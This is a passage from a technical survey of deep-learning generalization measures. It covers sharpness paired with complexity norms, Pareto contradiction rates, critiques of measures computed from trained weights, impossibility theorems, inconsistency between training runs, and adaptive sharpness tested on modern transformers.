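The simplest way to test sharpness and complexity together is linear regression. Cheng and colleagues fit the gap in loss as a constant plus a multiple of sharpness plus a multiple of complexity. They report R², the share of the variation in the gap that the fit accounts for, and check that the coefficients on sharpness and complexity are both positive.

Unlike a regression, which assumes a particular formula, the main test assumes only that a network with both lower sharpness and lower complexity than another should have a smaller generalization gap. A pair of networks is a candidate if one is lower on both measures. The Pareto contradiction rate is the share of candidates in which that network has the larger gap.

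Take four networks:

| Network | Sharpness | Complexity | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.45 |

The four networks form six pairs, five of which are candidates. The pair 2 and 3 is excluded because one network is flatter and the other is less complex. Among the candidates, only the pair 2 and 4 contradicts the prediction, since network 2 is lower on both measures but has the larger gap. The contradiction rate is therefore 1/5, or 20%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

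### The results

Cheng and colleagues trained at least 48 networks in each of twelve settings, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum. Each setting had one dataset, architecture and optimizer. They kept only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, which left 24 to 58 per setting. They also pooled networks from several settings.

The table gives contradiction rates for the infinitesimal and finite-scale forms of the trace. Rows use SGD unless labeled AdamW, and "no BN" means without batch normalization.

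| Networks | Weight norm, infinitesimal | Weight norm, finite | Function norm, infinitesimal | Function norm, finite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| ResNet18, AdamW, CIFAR-10 | 28.9% | 10.1% | 44.1% | 3.6% |
| ResNet18, no BN, CIFAR-10 | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG13, no BN, CIFAR-10 | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Vision transformer, AdamW, CIFAR-100 | 39.8% | 7.0% | 40.6% | 9.4% |
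| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| WideResNet, no BN, CIFAR-100 | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
| Four CIFAR-10 architectures pooled | 65.6% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| The same four, both optimizers pooled | 64.6% | 27.0% | 11.5% | 6.6% |

Moving to finite-scale sharpness usually helps, sometimes by a large margin. For ResNet18 without batch normalization, with the weight norm as complexity, it cuts the rate from 49.5% to 3.4% and raises R² from 0.21 to 0.68. There are exceptions, such as a vision transformer without layer normalization, where the finite-scale trace raised the rate from 24.5% to 39.5%. The choice between trace and top eigenvalue matters much less than the choice of scale. For VGG13 without batch normalization, with the weight norm as complexity, the trace and top eigenvalue give rates of 61.0% and 59.0% in their infinitesimal forms, and 3.0% and 5.6%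 in their finite-scale forms.

The function norm works far better than the weight norm when architectures are mixed. With the infinitesimal trace, the contradiction rate for the pooled CIFAR-10 networks is 65.6% with the weight norm and 4.1% with the function norm. Weight norms are evidently not comparable across architectures. The function norm is less reliable with AdamW, where the contradiction rate fell below 10% only with finite-scale sharpness.

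WideResNet without batch normalization is the one case where pairing sharpness with complexity clearly fails. Finite-scale sharpness paired with the function norm gives a rate of about 31%, and no other pair gets below 27.7%. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether this requires better measures of the same two factors or a third factor.

The evidence only partly supports their explanation that earlier results were poor because merging the factors lost information. Their own regressions merge the factors into a weighted sum and often do very well. For ordinary ResNet18, the finite-scale trace and function norm together give an R² of 0.95. Across both optimizers, however, the same pair has an R² of only 0.32 despite a contradiction rate of 6.6%, so one fixed sum does miss much of the pattern there. The study also changed other things, including the sharpness scale, the complexity measure and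 the training choices, so its better results may not come from keeping the factors apart.

### Does the function norm do the work alone?

The paper's appendix reports how often each measure ranks networks wrongly when used alone, counting every pair of networks. This also makes it possible to calculate how many pairs the contradiction rate covers. When sharpness and complexity disagree about two networks, exactly one of them is right, barring ties. Adding their separate error rates therefore counts each uncovered pair once and each contradiction twice. If PCR is the contradiction rate, it follows that

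share covered = (1 − sharpness error rate − complexity error rate) / (1 − 2 × PCR)

Applied to the finite-scale trace and the function norm, the formula gives the last column here:

| Networks | Function norm alone | Finite-scale trace alone | Contradiction rate of the two | Share of pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 25.7% | 13.3% | 1.5% | 63% |
| ResNet18, no BN | 16.2% | 19.1% | 1.5% | 67% |
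| VGG13, no BN | 13.1% | 17.5% | 3.4% | 74% |
| WideResNet | 10.9% | 5.8% | 1.7% | 86% |
| WideResNet, no BN | 29.1% | 46.3% | 31.3% | 66% |
| Four architectures pooled | 12.0% | 36.1% | 2.1% | 54% |

For the pooled networks, the contradiction rate of 2.1% leaves out 46% of the comparisons. The rate of 4.1%, which uses the infinitesimal trace, covers only about 21% of them. Used alone, that trace misranks 68.9% of the pooled pairs, so it rarely agrees with the function norm. The contradiction rate can therefore be low even when the sharpness measure does worse than guessing.

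The function norm alone makes a prediction for every pair and is wrong on 12.0% of the pooled pairs. Where the finite-scale trace disagrees with it, the function norm is wrong about 24% of the time, so it is still the better predictor there. Sharpness does add information, because the function norm's error rate falls to 2.1% on pairs where the two measures agree, and it would stay at about 12% if random numbers replaced the trace. A complete ranking still needs a rule for pairs where the measures disagree, and the contradiction rate does not provide one.

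The function norm is less dominant within single settings. Finite-scale sharpness outperforms it for ordinary ResNet18 and WideResNet, which supports using both measures. The pooled result also depends substantially on differences between architectures. About 73% of the pooled pairs compare different architectures, and the published rates imply that the function norm's error rate is about 10% on those pairs but 19% on pairs with the same architecture.

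### Larger outputs and the gap in loss

The function norm might predict the gap for a less interesting reason. Cheng and colleagues measure the gap in loss, and larger outputs can increase that gap without changing any classifications.

Suppose a two-class network classifies every training image correctly by a wide margin but gets 10% of test images wrong, each with the wrong class's logit 5 above the right one's. The loss on each mistake is about 5, so mistakes contribute 0.5 to the test loss. Doubling the output layer's weights and biases doubles every logit and the function norm. The mistakes then contribute 1.0, while the training loss stays near zero. The gap in loss roughly doubles, but the gap in error stays the same.

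Finite-scale sharpness also tends to rise, because the mistakes that the noise causes add more to the loss. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on how a network's layers interact, expected sharpness has an upper bound proportional to the average size of the outputs. The two factors may therefore agree partly because both reflect how confident the network is.

Neyshabur and colleagues also warned about comparing norms after cross-entropy training. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by enlarging its outputs, so the norm mostly reflects how long the network trained. They corrected for this by dividing norms by the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest other score. Cheng and colleagues required a training loss of at most 0.01, so their networks' final losses could still differ. Some networks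 may simply have trained further and ended up with both larger outputs and a larger gap in loss.

The function norm is still useful, since someone who cares about test loss may want to know about overconfidence. But the results don't show that it predicts how many more mistakes a network will make on new data. Repeating the analysis with the gap in error, or with outputs divided by the margin, would help show whether it does.

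### A bound for transformers

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, use sharpness and norm together to explain why transformers generalize better on some tasks than on others. Their tasks take a string of T bits. The target is a weighted sum of ω parity checks, each of which tests whether an even number of D chosen bits are 1. The argument has three steps:

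1. Build a small transformer by hand that computes the target exactly. Its Hessian trace grows at most in proportion to ωD³, and its squared norm at most in proportion to D³ + ωD(log T)².
2. Assume that training finds a network that fits the data perfectly and has neither a larger norm nor greater sharpness than the hand-built one.
3. Put the hand-built network's values into a PAC-Bayes bound. This limits the trained network's expected loss under weight noise, even though nobody has examined its weights.

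Penalizing sharpness and norm during training does not establish the second step, because a network could lower one by raising the other. Lintilhac and Shaikh defend the step by showing that a simple rescaling lowers both quantities in the hand-built network, so better solutions exist. They also trained transformers on 20-bit strings, in which both quantities were around a hundred times lower than in the hand-built versions. As the bound predicts, the measured gap grew more than proportionally with D, and more steeply when ω was larger.

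The same method gives a reason writing out intermediate steps helps. To find the parity of T bits in one pass, a transformer needs a check with D = T. If it updates a running parity one bit at a time, each step needs only D = 2. The bound on the error then grows linearly with T instead of exponentially.

For ten two-bit checks on 20-bit strings and a million training examples, the bound that includes sharpness limits the loss to 0.327, while a bound by Edelman and colleagues that uses only norms gives 1.01. Adding sharpness helps here, but the result is fragile because the 0.327 figure relies on a measured estimate of how the Hessian changes under noise. The version with a proof for every term needs about two billion examples to be informative, although only about a million different 20-bit strings exist.

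The comparison also depends on a constant for how widely the loss varies between inputs. Lintilhac and Shaikh estimated it to be between 0.01 and 0.1 and used 0.01. At 0.1, their bound would be about 1.1 even without the measured term, which is looser than the norm-only bound. With enough data, the norm-only bound is tighter whatever the constant's value, because it shrinks as 1/√n, while theirs shrinks only as 1/∛n.

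The theory supports pairing sharpness with complexity to compare the difficulty of tasks. For a given task, it gives the same guarantee to every network that meets its assumptions, so it cannot rank those networks.

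## The case against measures computed from trained weights

Sharpness, gradient noise and norms are all computed from the weights of a trained network. Zhang and Louis call such numbers post-mortem measures and argue that many of them are fragile, meaning that a small change in training can alter the measure enormously while hardly affecting test error. If they are right, combining two such measures does not fix the problem unless their errors cancel. Other researchers have proved limits on what any such formula can do, or have turned to comparing several training runs.

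### Small changes in training

Zhang and Louis keep the data and architecture fixed, vary one training choice, and check whether the measure changes much more than the test error. Their main example is the path norm of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. They trained it on 100 to 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a collection of small clothing photographs in ten classes.

| Optimizer | Learning rate | Typical path norm | Change as the training set grows |
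|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | starts near 100,000 | falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | near 0.1 | no steady direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | starts at 100,000 to 1,000,000 | falls by a factor of about 10,000 |

Test error barely differed between the three settings. As more labels were randomized, the path norm fell under SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 but rose with a learning rate of 0.1.

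The path norm also kept rising once the network, trained with Adam, had reached 100% training accuracy after about 114 epochs. Zhang and Louis suggest that the norm rises because cross-entropy still falls when a network enlarges its outputs, and that Adam amplifies the increase more than SGD does.

They also suspect that the optimizer and learning rate affect which solution training finds. Their earlier work on linear regression offers a simple case. With more weights than examples, many solutions fit perfectly, and one can choose the one with the smallest ℓp norm (the p-th root of the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power p). As the amount of data grows, the ℓr norm of that solution moves steadily in one direction if r is below 2(p − 1) and levels off if r is above it. The sum of absolute weights (r = 1) therefore keeps moving if training picks the p = 2 solution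 but levels off if it picks the p = 1.2 solution. That the same mechanism operates in ResNet-50 is a conjecture.

A version of the PAC-Bayes measure from Jiang and colleagues' comparison combines the weight norm with the amount of noise the weights tolerate. Its trend depended less on training settings than the path norm's did. But at each training set size, its value was nearly the same on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though test errors on these datasets differ widely and fall at different rates as the training set grows.

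The measure did little better with random labels. Under Adam with a learning rate of 0.01, it rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 as more labels became random. Under SGD with the same learning rate, it stayed between 12 and 13. Changing the optimizer roughly tripled the measure, while randomizing the labels raised it by about a third at most. The measure therefore fails Neyshabur and colleagues' requirement that it be much lower for true labels than for random ones.

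### Larger weights, same function

Normalization layers make many networks at least approximately scale-invariant, so multiplying all the weights w by a positive number c leaves the function unchanged. The gradient at cw is 1/c times as long as at w, because a step there must be c times as long to have the same effect on the function. Training from cw therefore needs a learning rate c² times as large to change the function at the same rate as training from w.

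Zhang and Louis use this to prove that a run with a fixed learning rate and weight decay has an equivalent run in which the learning rate grows exponentially and the weight decay changes over time. Both runs compute exactly the same function after every step, but the second run's weights grow steadily relative to the first's. If they grow by 0.1% per step relative to the first's, then after 10,000 steps they are about 22,000 times as large, and their squared norm is nearly 500 million times as large. In an experiment with a normalized network on MNIST, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while test error stayed near 10%.

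Dinh and colleagues rescaled networks by hand after training, whereas these weights come from a training run, though one with an unusual schedule. The result is evidence only against measures that depend on the overall size of the weights. Adaptive sharpness is the same for both networks because its perturbations scale with the weights.

### An instability score

To compare many measures at once, Zhang and Louis define the conditional measure spread. They take all pairs of runs with the same data and architecture whose test errors differ by at most a set tolerance, here one percentage point. For each pair they compute |log A − log B|, where A and B are the two values of the measure. The score is the median of these differences over all pairs. If the measure typically differs by a factor of three within a pair, the score is log 3, or about 1.1.

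A second score isolates the effect of training choices by subtracting the median for pairs that differ only in random seed from the median for pairs with different settings. Negative results are set to zero. The score for the path norm is about 1.18, so seeds alone do not explain the spread.

The experiment used three architectures on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with seven learning rates, two optimizers, two stopping rules and eight seeds. The table gives the first score as the factor by which a measure typically differs between two runs with nearly equal test error.

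| Measure | Typical factor |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1.00 |
| PAC-Bayes bound, noise scaled to each weight | 1.09 |
| Flatness, noise scaled to each weight | 1.27 |
| Flatness, equal noise in every weight | 1.52 |
| PAC-Bayes measure above | 1.68 |
| Weight norm | 2.45 |
| Path norm | 2.92 |
| Distance from starting weights | 4.08 |
| Product of the layers' largest stretch factors | about 10²⁸ |

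The weight count scores perfectly, so Zhang and Louis accept that stability is necessary but not sufficient. The low factor in the second row may have the same cause, since Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that a bound of this kind mostly reflects the number of weights. The third row is more favorable to sharpness.

The score also has a weakness as a test of ranking, because it records only how much a measure varies between networks with the same error. Ranking depends on whether that variation is smaller than the variation between networks with different errors. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the product in the last row has a logarithmic spread of about 54. Taking the fiftieth root of the product would cut this to about 1.1, close to the path norm's score, without changing the order of any two networks.

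The evidence is strongest against norms and norm-based bounds. The measures tested do not include the trace of the Hessian H, the TIC term, or Cheng and colleagues' pairing of finite-scale sharpness with the function norm. Zhang and Louis claim only that many measures are fragile, which is weaker than claiming that no formula based on the final weights can predict the generalization gap.

### Measuring functions before training

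Their preferred alternative ignores the trained weights. Give a network random weights, and ask how likely it is to classify all n training examples correctly. This probability, P(S), is the marginal likelihood. If it is relatively high, the architecture already favours functions that fit the data. For two classes, with probability at least 1 − δ over training sets and 1 − γ over functions drawn at random from those that fit, the error ε satisfies

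−ln(1 − ε) < [ln(1/P(S)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (n − 1)

If n = 10,000, δ = γ = 0.05 and P(S) = e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the bound on the error is about 9.7%, so even a tiny probability can give a useful guarantee. Random labels have an average probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which gives a bound of about 50%, the error rate of guessing.

Nobody can estimate such probabilities by drawing random networks until one fits. As a network becomes very wide, its outputs under random weights follow a Gaussian process, so Zhang and Louis use existing approximations of P(S) for Gaussian processes. On two-class versions of the datasets, the resulting bound ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly and followed the fall in error as the training set grew.

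They also tested the bound by shuffling the pixels of MNIST images. Applying one shuffle to every image makes no difference to a fully connected network, because it doesn't use information about which pixels are neighbours. Its test error stayed near 3% and the bound stayed at 0.142. With independent shuffles for training and test images, the error rose to about 50% and the bound to 0.532. For ResNet-50, which does use neighbouring pixels, a single shared shuffle raised both the test error and the bound, which went from 0.101 to 0.170.

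The bound gives every network with the same architecture and training data the same value, so it cannot replace a generalization measure in the usual sense. For example, it cannot be used to determine which of two learning rates or optimizers worked better. Zhang and Louis discuss the objection that such choices do affect generalization, so a measure should respond to them. They reply that they object only to large changes in a measure when the error and predictions hardly change.

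Another objection is that better normalized measures already exist, and that the fragility mostly reflects crude versions. The paper that reported the fragility tested several normalized versions and still found reversals, but it presents its tests as a standard for new measures to meet rather than a reason to abandon the field. This concedes a good deal, since much recent work on sharpness also aims for invariance to rescaling.

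Critics can also point out that the Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks, which do not learn features as practical networks do, and that the bound applies to a randomly drawn function rather than the trained network. Zhang and Louis agree and call the bound a calibration tool. Where the bound stops tracking the error but an invariant measure of trained weights still tracks it, they would count that in favour of the invariant measure.

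### An impossibility theorem

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove a more general limit in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. They call a generalization bound uniformly tight if it is close to the loss on new data for all learning algorithms and all data distributions. Their first theorem states that no bound computed from the training set and the learned function can be uniformly tight in the overparameterized setting.

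Gastpar and colleagues call a setting "overparameterized" when the sample is too small for any algorithm to learn every distribution under consideration. The term usually means having more weights than training examples.

A measure computed only from the training set and the trained network cannot predict error accurately in every case. Suppose there are 100 equally likely inputs with two possible labels, and a network fits a training set that contains at most 50 of them. In one case, the true labels of the unseen inputs all match the network's predictions, so its error is zero. In another, those labels are coin flips, so the network gets about half of the unseen inputs wrong and its error is about 25% or more. The training set and the network are the same in both cases, so the measure must be the same too. Even an estimate of 12.5%, halfway between 0 and 25%, would be off by at least about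 12.5 percentage points in each case.

The theorem concerns classes of functions with VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the sample size is at most d/2, any estimate of the error computed only from the training set and the network is off by at least about 1/8 for roughly half of all pairs of algorithm and distribution. This includes estimates based on sharpness, even if they also use the gradient covariance C or a norm. The theorem does not cover a TIC term computed on held-out data, as in Thomas and colleagues' experiments, because that term uses further examples.

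The first theorem leaves open whether sharpness might work for networks trained by SGD alone. A second theorem covers bounds that depend on the algorithm and shows a trade-off between learning well and having a tight bound. An algorithm that always returns the same classifier learns nothing, but its training error is a fair estimate of its error on new data. If an algorithm learns well on certain distributions, no bound can be tight for it on all distributions. A tight bound therefore requires some assumption about the data, even when the optimizer is known.

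A bound could still be tight for ordinary training on data with suitable structure, because real images and text are not labelled arbitrarily. The theorems also concern estimating the loss, not ranking networks. A measure that always equalled 100 times the gap would be useless as an estimate but would rank networks perfectly.

Ranking networks by how well they generalize still requires assumptions. If two networks fit the same training set but disagree elsewhere, the true labels could match either one, and a formula that uses only the training set and the networks ranks them the same way in both cases. No such formula can be right for every possible dataset, but one could still work for ordinary networks on natural data.

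Dziugaite and colleagues asked only that a measure rise with the generalization error across a range of training environments. Most of their 24 measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, but every measure had at least one environment where it always predicted the wrong direction of change. These are failures of the particular measures tested, and the impossibility theorems do not imply that every ranking measure must share them.

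A bound can also be tight without showing why. Zhang and Louis examined Lotfi and colleagues' 2022 compression bounds, which are among the tightest for deep networks. Each one bounds the error of a compressed copy of the network by adding the copy's training error to a complexity term. As the training set grew, the complexity term hardly changed, while the copy's training error rose towards its test error. The bound was close to the true error mainly because compression had made the network worse on its training data.

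### Disagreement between training runs

If one trained network does not contain enough information, several might. Johnson and Zhang (2023), in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, compare the predictions of networks that come from the same training procedure. They define two quantities, both as Kullback–Leibler divergences averaged over new inputs:

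- Inconsistency is the divergence between the predictions of two networks trained on the same data with different random choices, such as starting weights and batch order.
- Instability is the divergence between the *average* predictions of networks trained on one dataset and those of networks trained on another dataset from the same source.

The divergence between two runs' predictions can be computed without labels. Suppose one run gives the first of two classes a probability of 0.9 and another run gives it 0.6. The KL divergence from the first prediction to the second is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Earlier work counted only how often two networks choose different classes, which would be zero here because both runs choose the first class.

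Johnson and Zhang prove a bound on the expected gap in a bounded loss. Under a mild condition it takes the form

gap ≤ 2κ √(D · I / n)

where D is inconsistency plus instability, κ depends on how quickly the loss changes with the predictions, and I is the mutual information between the weights and the training data. I is high if the training data largely determine the final weights. Making training more random tends to lower I but raises inconsistency, so D alone does not determine the bound. Nobody can realistically estimate I for a deep network.

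Their experiments show when it is safe to ignore I. With a constant learning rate, the weights keep fluctuating at the end of training, and a larger rate raised inconsistency without a matching rise in the gap. D therefore predicted the gap only among runs with the same learning rate. When they shrank the learning rate towards zero or averaged the weights over many steps, D predicted the gap well across different settings. Inconsistency alone predicted it nearly as well, and can be measured without several training sets.

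They then compared inconsistency with sharpness in ten combinations of data and network. For each combination, they trained networks in at least four ways: with the standard loss, with SAM, with a penalty on disagreement between two networks trained side by side, and with both. They fitted a straight line from each measure to the gap in loss on all networks but one, used it to predict the remaining network's gap, and averaged the errors. All quantities had a standard deviation of 1, so an error near 1 is very poor.

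| Data and network | Inconsistency | 1-sharpness | Top eigenvalue of H | Better sharpness measure on held-out labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.10 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Food photographs, vision transformer | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Food photographs, MLP-Mixer | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
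| Dog photographs, EfficientNet | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Car photographs, EfficientNet | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Text (MNLI), RoBERTa | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Text (QNLI), RoBERTa | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Food photographs, ResNet-18 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The 1-sharpness column shows how much the loss on single examples rises after a small step in a harmful direction. Inconsistency beat both training-set sharpness measures in all ten cases. Because it had the advantage of extra unlabelled data, Johnson and Zhang also computed sharpness on held-out labelled data. The better of the two sharpness measures then beat inconsistency on CIFAR-10 and the car photographs, but inconsistency still did better in the other eight cases.

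This is good evidence that runs can contain information that these two sharpness measures miss. But each case has only 16 to 20 networks, about half of them trained with a penalty on disagreement. Inconsistency may predict the gaps among these networks more easily than gaps that come from differences in batch size or weight decay, which other studies examine. The comparison also left out adaptive sharpness. Confidence could explain part of the result, as it might for the function norm, because overconfident mistakes raise both the test loss and the divergence between runs that make different mistakes.

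Estimating inconsistency requires several full training runs with the same settings, plus unlabelled inputs from outside the training set. Johnson and Zhang used four runs per procedure in the comparison with sharpness. To estimate instability as well, they used 32 runs per procedure on CIFAR, eight on each of four separate training sets. Someone with only one trained network cannot compute either quantity.

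### Following the gap during training

Yang and Chaudhari (2025), in *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning*, instead calculate how the gap builds up over time. They train a network on all n examples, and then train it again from the same starting weights without example i. The loss on that example is usually higher in the second run, which never saw it. The average of this difference over examples, Δ, approximates the generalization gap in loss, as in leave-one-out cross-validation. It starts at zero and follows the equation

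dΔ/dt = ε(t) − c(t)Δ(t)

The perturbation factor ε measures how strongly the extra example in one run drives the two runs apart. It equals the trace of the centred gradient covariance divided by n − 1, so removing one example changes training more when the examples' gradients differ more.

The contraction factor c describes how strongly the n − 1 shared examples pull the two runs back together. When the runs are close, c depends mainly on the Hessian H, through a weighted average of gᵢᵀHδᵢ / gᵢᵀδᵢ, where δᵢ is the difference between the two runs' weights. More curvature along these differences makes the runs contract faster and the generalization gap smaller, which is the opposite of what the simple argument for flat minima predicts.

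If both factors settle at constant values, Δ settles at ε/c. In the one-weight regression used to explain the TIC, with 100 examples and noise variance 1, ε is 1/99 and c is about 1, so Δ is about 0.01, which matches the TIC term. But in an interpolating network, both factors can shrink towards zero. Suppose ε is 0.1 for one unit of time and zero afterwards, with no contraction. Δ rises to 0.1 and stays there, although the final gradient covariance is zero. The final weights no longer show how the gap arose, which is a strong theoretical reason to keep a record of training.

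The table compares the true gap in loss with three estimates for two-class tasks. The first measures Δ directly from the extra runs. The second integrates the equation using the exact ε, and the third uses an approximate ε that Yang and Chaudhari derive from the network's errors before training.

| Network and data | True gap | Direct Δ | Equation, exact ε | Equation, approximate ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
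| Fully connected, 50,000 MNIST images | 0.038 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Fully connected, 2,000 MNIST images | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.132 | 0.130 |
| The same, random labels | 1.372 | 1.441 | 1.532 | 0.501 |
| Fully connected, 2,000 CIFAR-10 images | 0.751 | 0.794 | 0.825 | 0.695 |
| Wide residual, 2,000 CIFAR-10 images | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.070 |
| Vision transformer, 2,000 CIFAR-10 images | 0.036 | 0.041 | 0.017 | 0.024 |
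| Fully connected, artificial data | 0.045 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

The exact version usually comes within about 20% of the true gap, but on the vision transformer and the artificial data it estimates only about half the gap. The main accuracy figures the paper reports look better because they are for estimates of the whole test loss, most of which can be training loss. Training of the vision transformer stopped at a loss of 0.512, so an error of about 3% in its test loss is an error of about 50% in the gap.

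The approximate version writes the gap as r₀ᵀKr₀, where r₀ describes how, before training, the loss on each training example depends on the network's output, and K is a matrix built up over the whole run. The gap is small if r₀ lies mostly in directions where K is small. With true MNIST labels, 87% of r₀ lay in the 5% of directions where K was smallest, compared with 8% for random labels. This percentage clearly distinguishes the two tasks, even though the estimated gap for random labels is far too low.

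The estimates in the table used gradients recorded throughout training and about 100 additional training runs, each leaving out 10 or 100 examples. The largest network had about 311,000 weights. The estimates need no held-out labels, but the formula for c has Δ in its denominator, so calculating c requires the losses that give Δ directly. The direct estimate uses the same runs and is usually slightly closer to the true gap, so for now the equation is more useful for explaining a gap than for predicting one.

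## Does sharpness fail because it is badly defined?

Adaptive sharpness stays the same when a network's weights are rescaled, but it predicts generalization less well on modern networks than on the small datasets where researchers first tested it. This suggests that sensitivity to rescaling is not the only problem with sharpness. Sharpness may still be badly defined in some other way, for example because researchers use the wrong perturbation size or the wrong summary of the Hessian H. Or curvature may leave out something that affects generalization, in which case no definition of sharpness will be good enough.

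### Adaptive sharpness on modern networks

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on several collections of large transformers that other researchers had trained:

- 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet from scratch, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, and similar networks that first trained on a larger version of ImageNet
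- 72 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions: the original and 71 copies fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings
- 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI task) and differing only in their random seeds

They also trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept those with a training error of at most 1%. All networks within each collection had the same architecture, which makes the test easier than the one by Jiang and colleagues, who mixed depths and widths.

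The team also tested different definitions of sharpness. Worst-case sharpness is based on the most damaging perturbation, while average-case sharpness is based on random ones. If a network already classifies its training data correctly, scaling up its outputs is enough to push both measures towards zero. To remove this effect, the team also computed versions with normalized logits, dividing each example's logits by their standard deviation across classes.

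The table gives Kendall's τ between adaptive sharpness and test error. Each cell shows the lowest and highest τ over the three or four perturbation sizes tried. The researchers report similar trends for the generalization gap.

| Networks | Worst-case, normalized | Worst-case, raw | Average-case, normalized | Average-case, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, ImageNet only | −0.11 to 0.09 | −0.42 to −0.34 | 0.42 to 0.46 | −0.55 to 0.13 |
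| Vision transformers, larger ImageNet first | −0.49 to −0.45 | −0.13 to −0.10 | −0.25 to −0.11 | −0.11 to −0.02 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.08 to 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.20 | −0.21 to −0.03 | 0.06 to 0.19 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI | −0.09 to 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.04 | −0.37 to 0.01 | −0.34 to 0.04 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −0.04 to 0.30 | −0.36 to 0.26 | −0.46 to 0.18 | −0.53 to −0.20 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | −0.39 to −0.20 | −0.68 to −0.18 | −0.40 to −0.11 | −0.46 to −0.41 |

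Normalized average-case sharpness on the transformers trained only on ImageNet is the only combination of measure and networks that shows a clear positive correlation at every perturbation size. The same measure has a negative correlation for the networks that first trained on the larger dataset, so someone who chose it because it worked on the first collection would have ranked the networks in the second slightly worse than chance.

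On CIFAR-10, the team tried twelve definitions of sharpness at four sizes each, including ordinary sharpness without the adaptive scaling. For the vision transformers, all 48 correlations were negative. For the ResNets, the correlations for ordinary sharpness were all positive, between 0.14 and 0.30, while those for adaptive sharpness with raw logits were mostly negative. So removing the rescaling problem made the ranking worse in this case.

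Sharpness was no better a predictor of error on unfamiliar data. For the CLIP networks, the τ between raw worst-case sharpness and error on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs unusually hard for image classifiers, was as low as −0.58, meaning that flatter networks tended to make more mistakes.

### Subgroups and learning rates

Some of the CIFAR-10 networks trained with data augmentation, some with mixup (training on blends of two images), and some with both or neither. Among ResNets with the same combination, sharper networks did have higher test error, and the correlation was strong. It broke down when Andriushchenko and colleagues pooled the groups. An invented example shows how this can happen:

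| Network | Augmentation | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 1 | 8% |
| 2 | no | 2 | 9% |
| 3 | yes | 3 | 4% |
| 4 | yes | 4 | 5% |

Sharpness gives the correct ranking within both groups but the wrong order in all four comparisons between them, so the pooled τ is (2 − 4)/6, or about −0.33. For the vision transformers, sharpness had no strong positive correlation with test error even within groups.

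Sharpness may give good results within groups because it mostly reflects the learning rate. In both architectures, networks trained with higher learning rates had lower adaptive sharpness. A high learning rate often helps a network trained from scratch, so flatter networks then do better. In fine-tuning, it can destroy useful features the network already had, and the fine-tuned CLIP networks with higher learning rates did worse on unfamiliar images. Andriushchenko and colleagues add that earlier studies mainly varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, which all change the amount of noise in training. Those studies may therefore have repeatedly confirmed the same relationship.

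They also argue that the right definition depends on the data. Their example is a linear model whose coefficients are products of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. With suitable scaling and very small perturbations, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest one. Take two solutions with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The sums are 1 and 2, so the first solution is flatter on average. The largest coefficients are 1 and 0.5, so the second is flatter in the worst case. The sum is the better guide if only a few inputs matter, and the largest coefficient is better if all of them matter about equally, so choosing between them requires information about the data that the definition of sharpness does not provide.

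### Symmetries that adaptive sharpness misses

da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, blame the definition. Adaptive sharpness corrects for multiplying some weights and dividing others, but a transformer allows many more changes that leave its function the same. Its attention layers compare positions in the input by using the product of a "query" matrix and a "key" matrix. One can multiply the first by any invertible matrix and undo this in the second.

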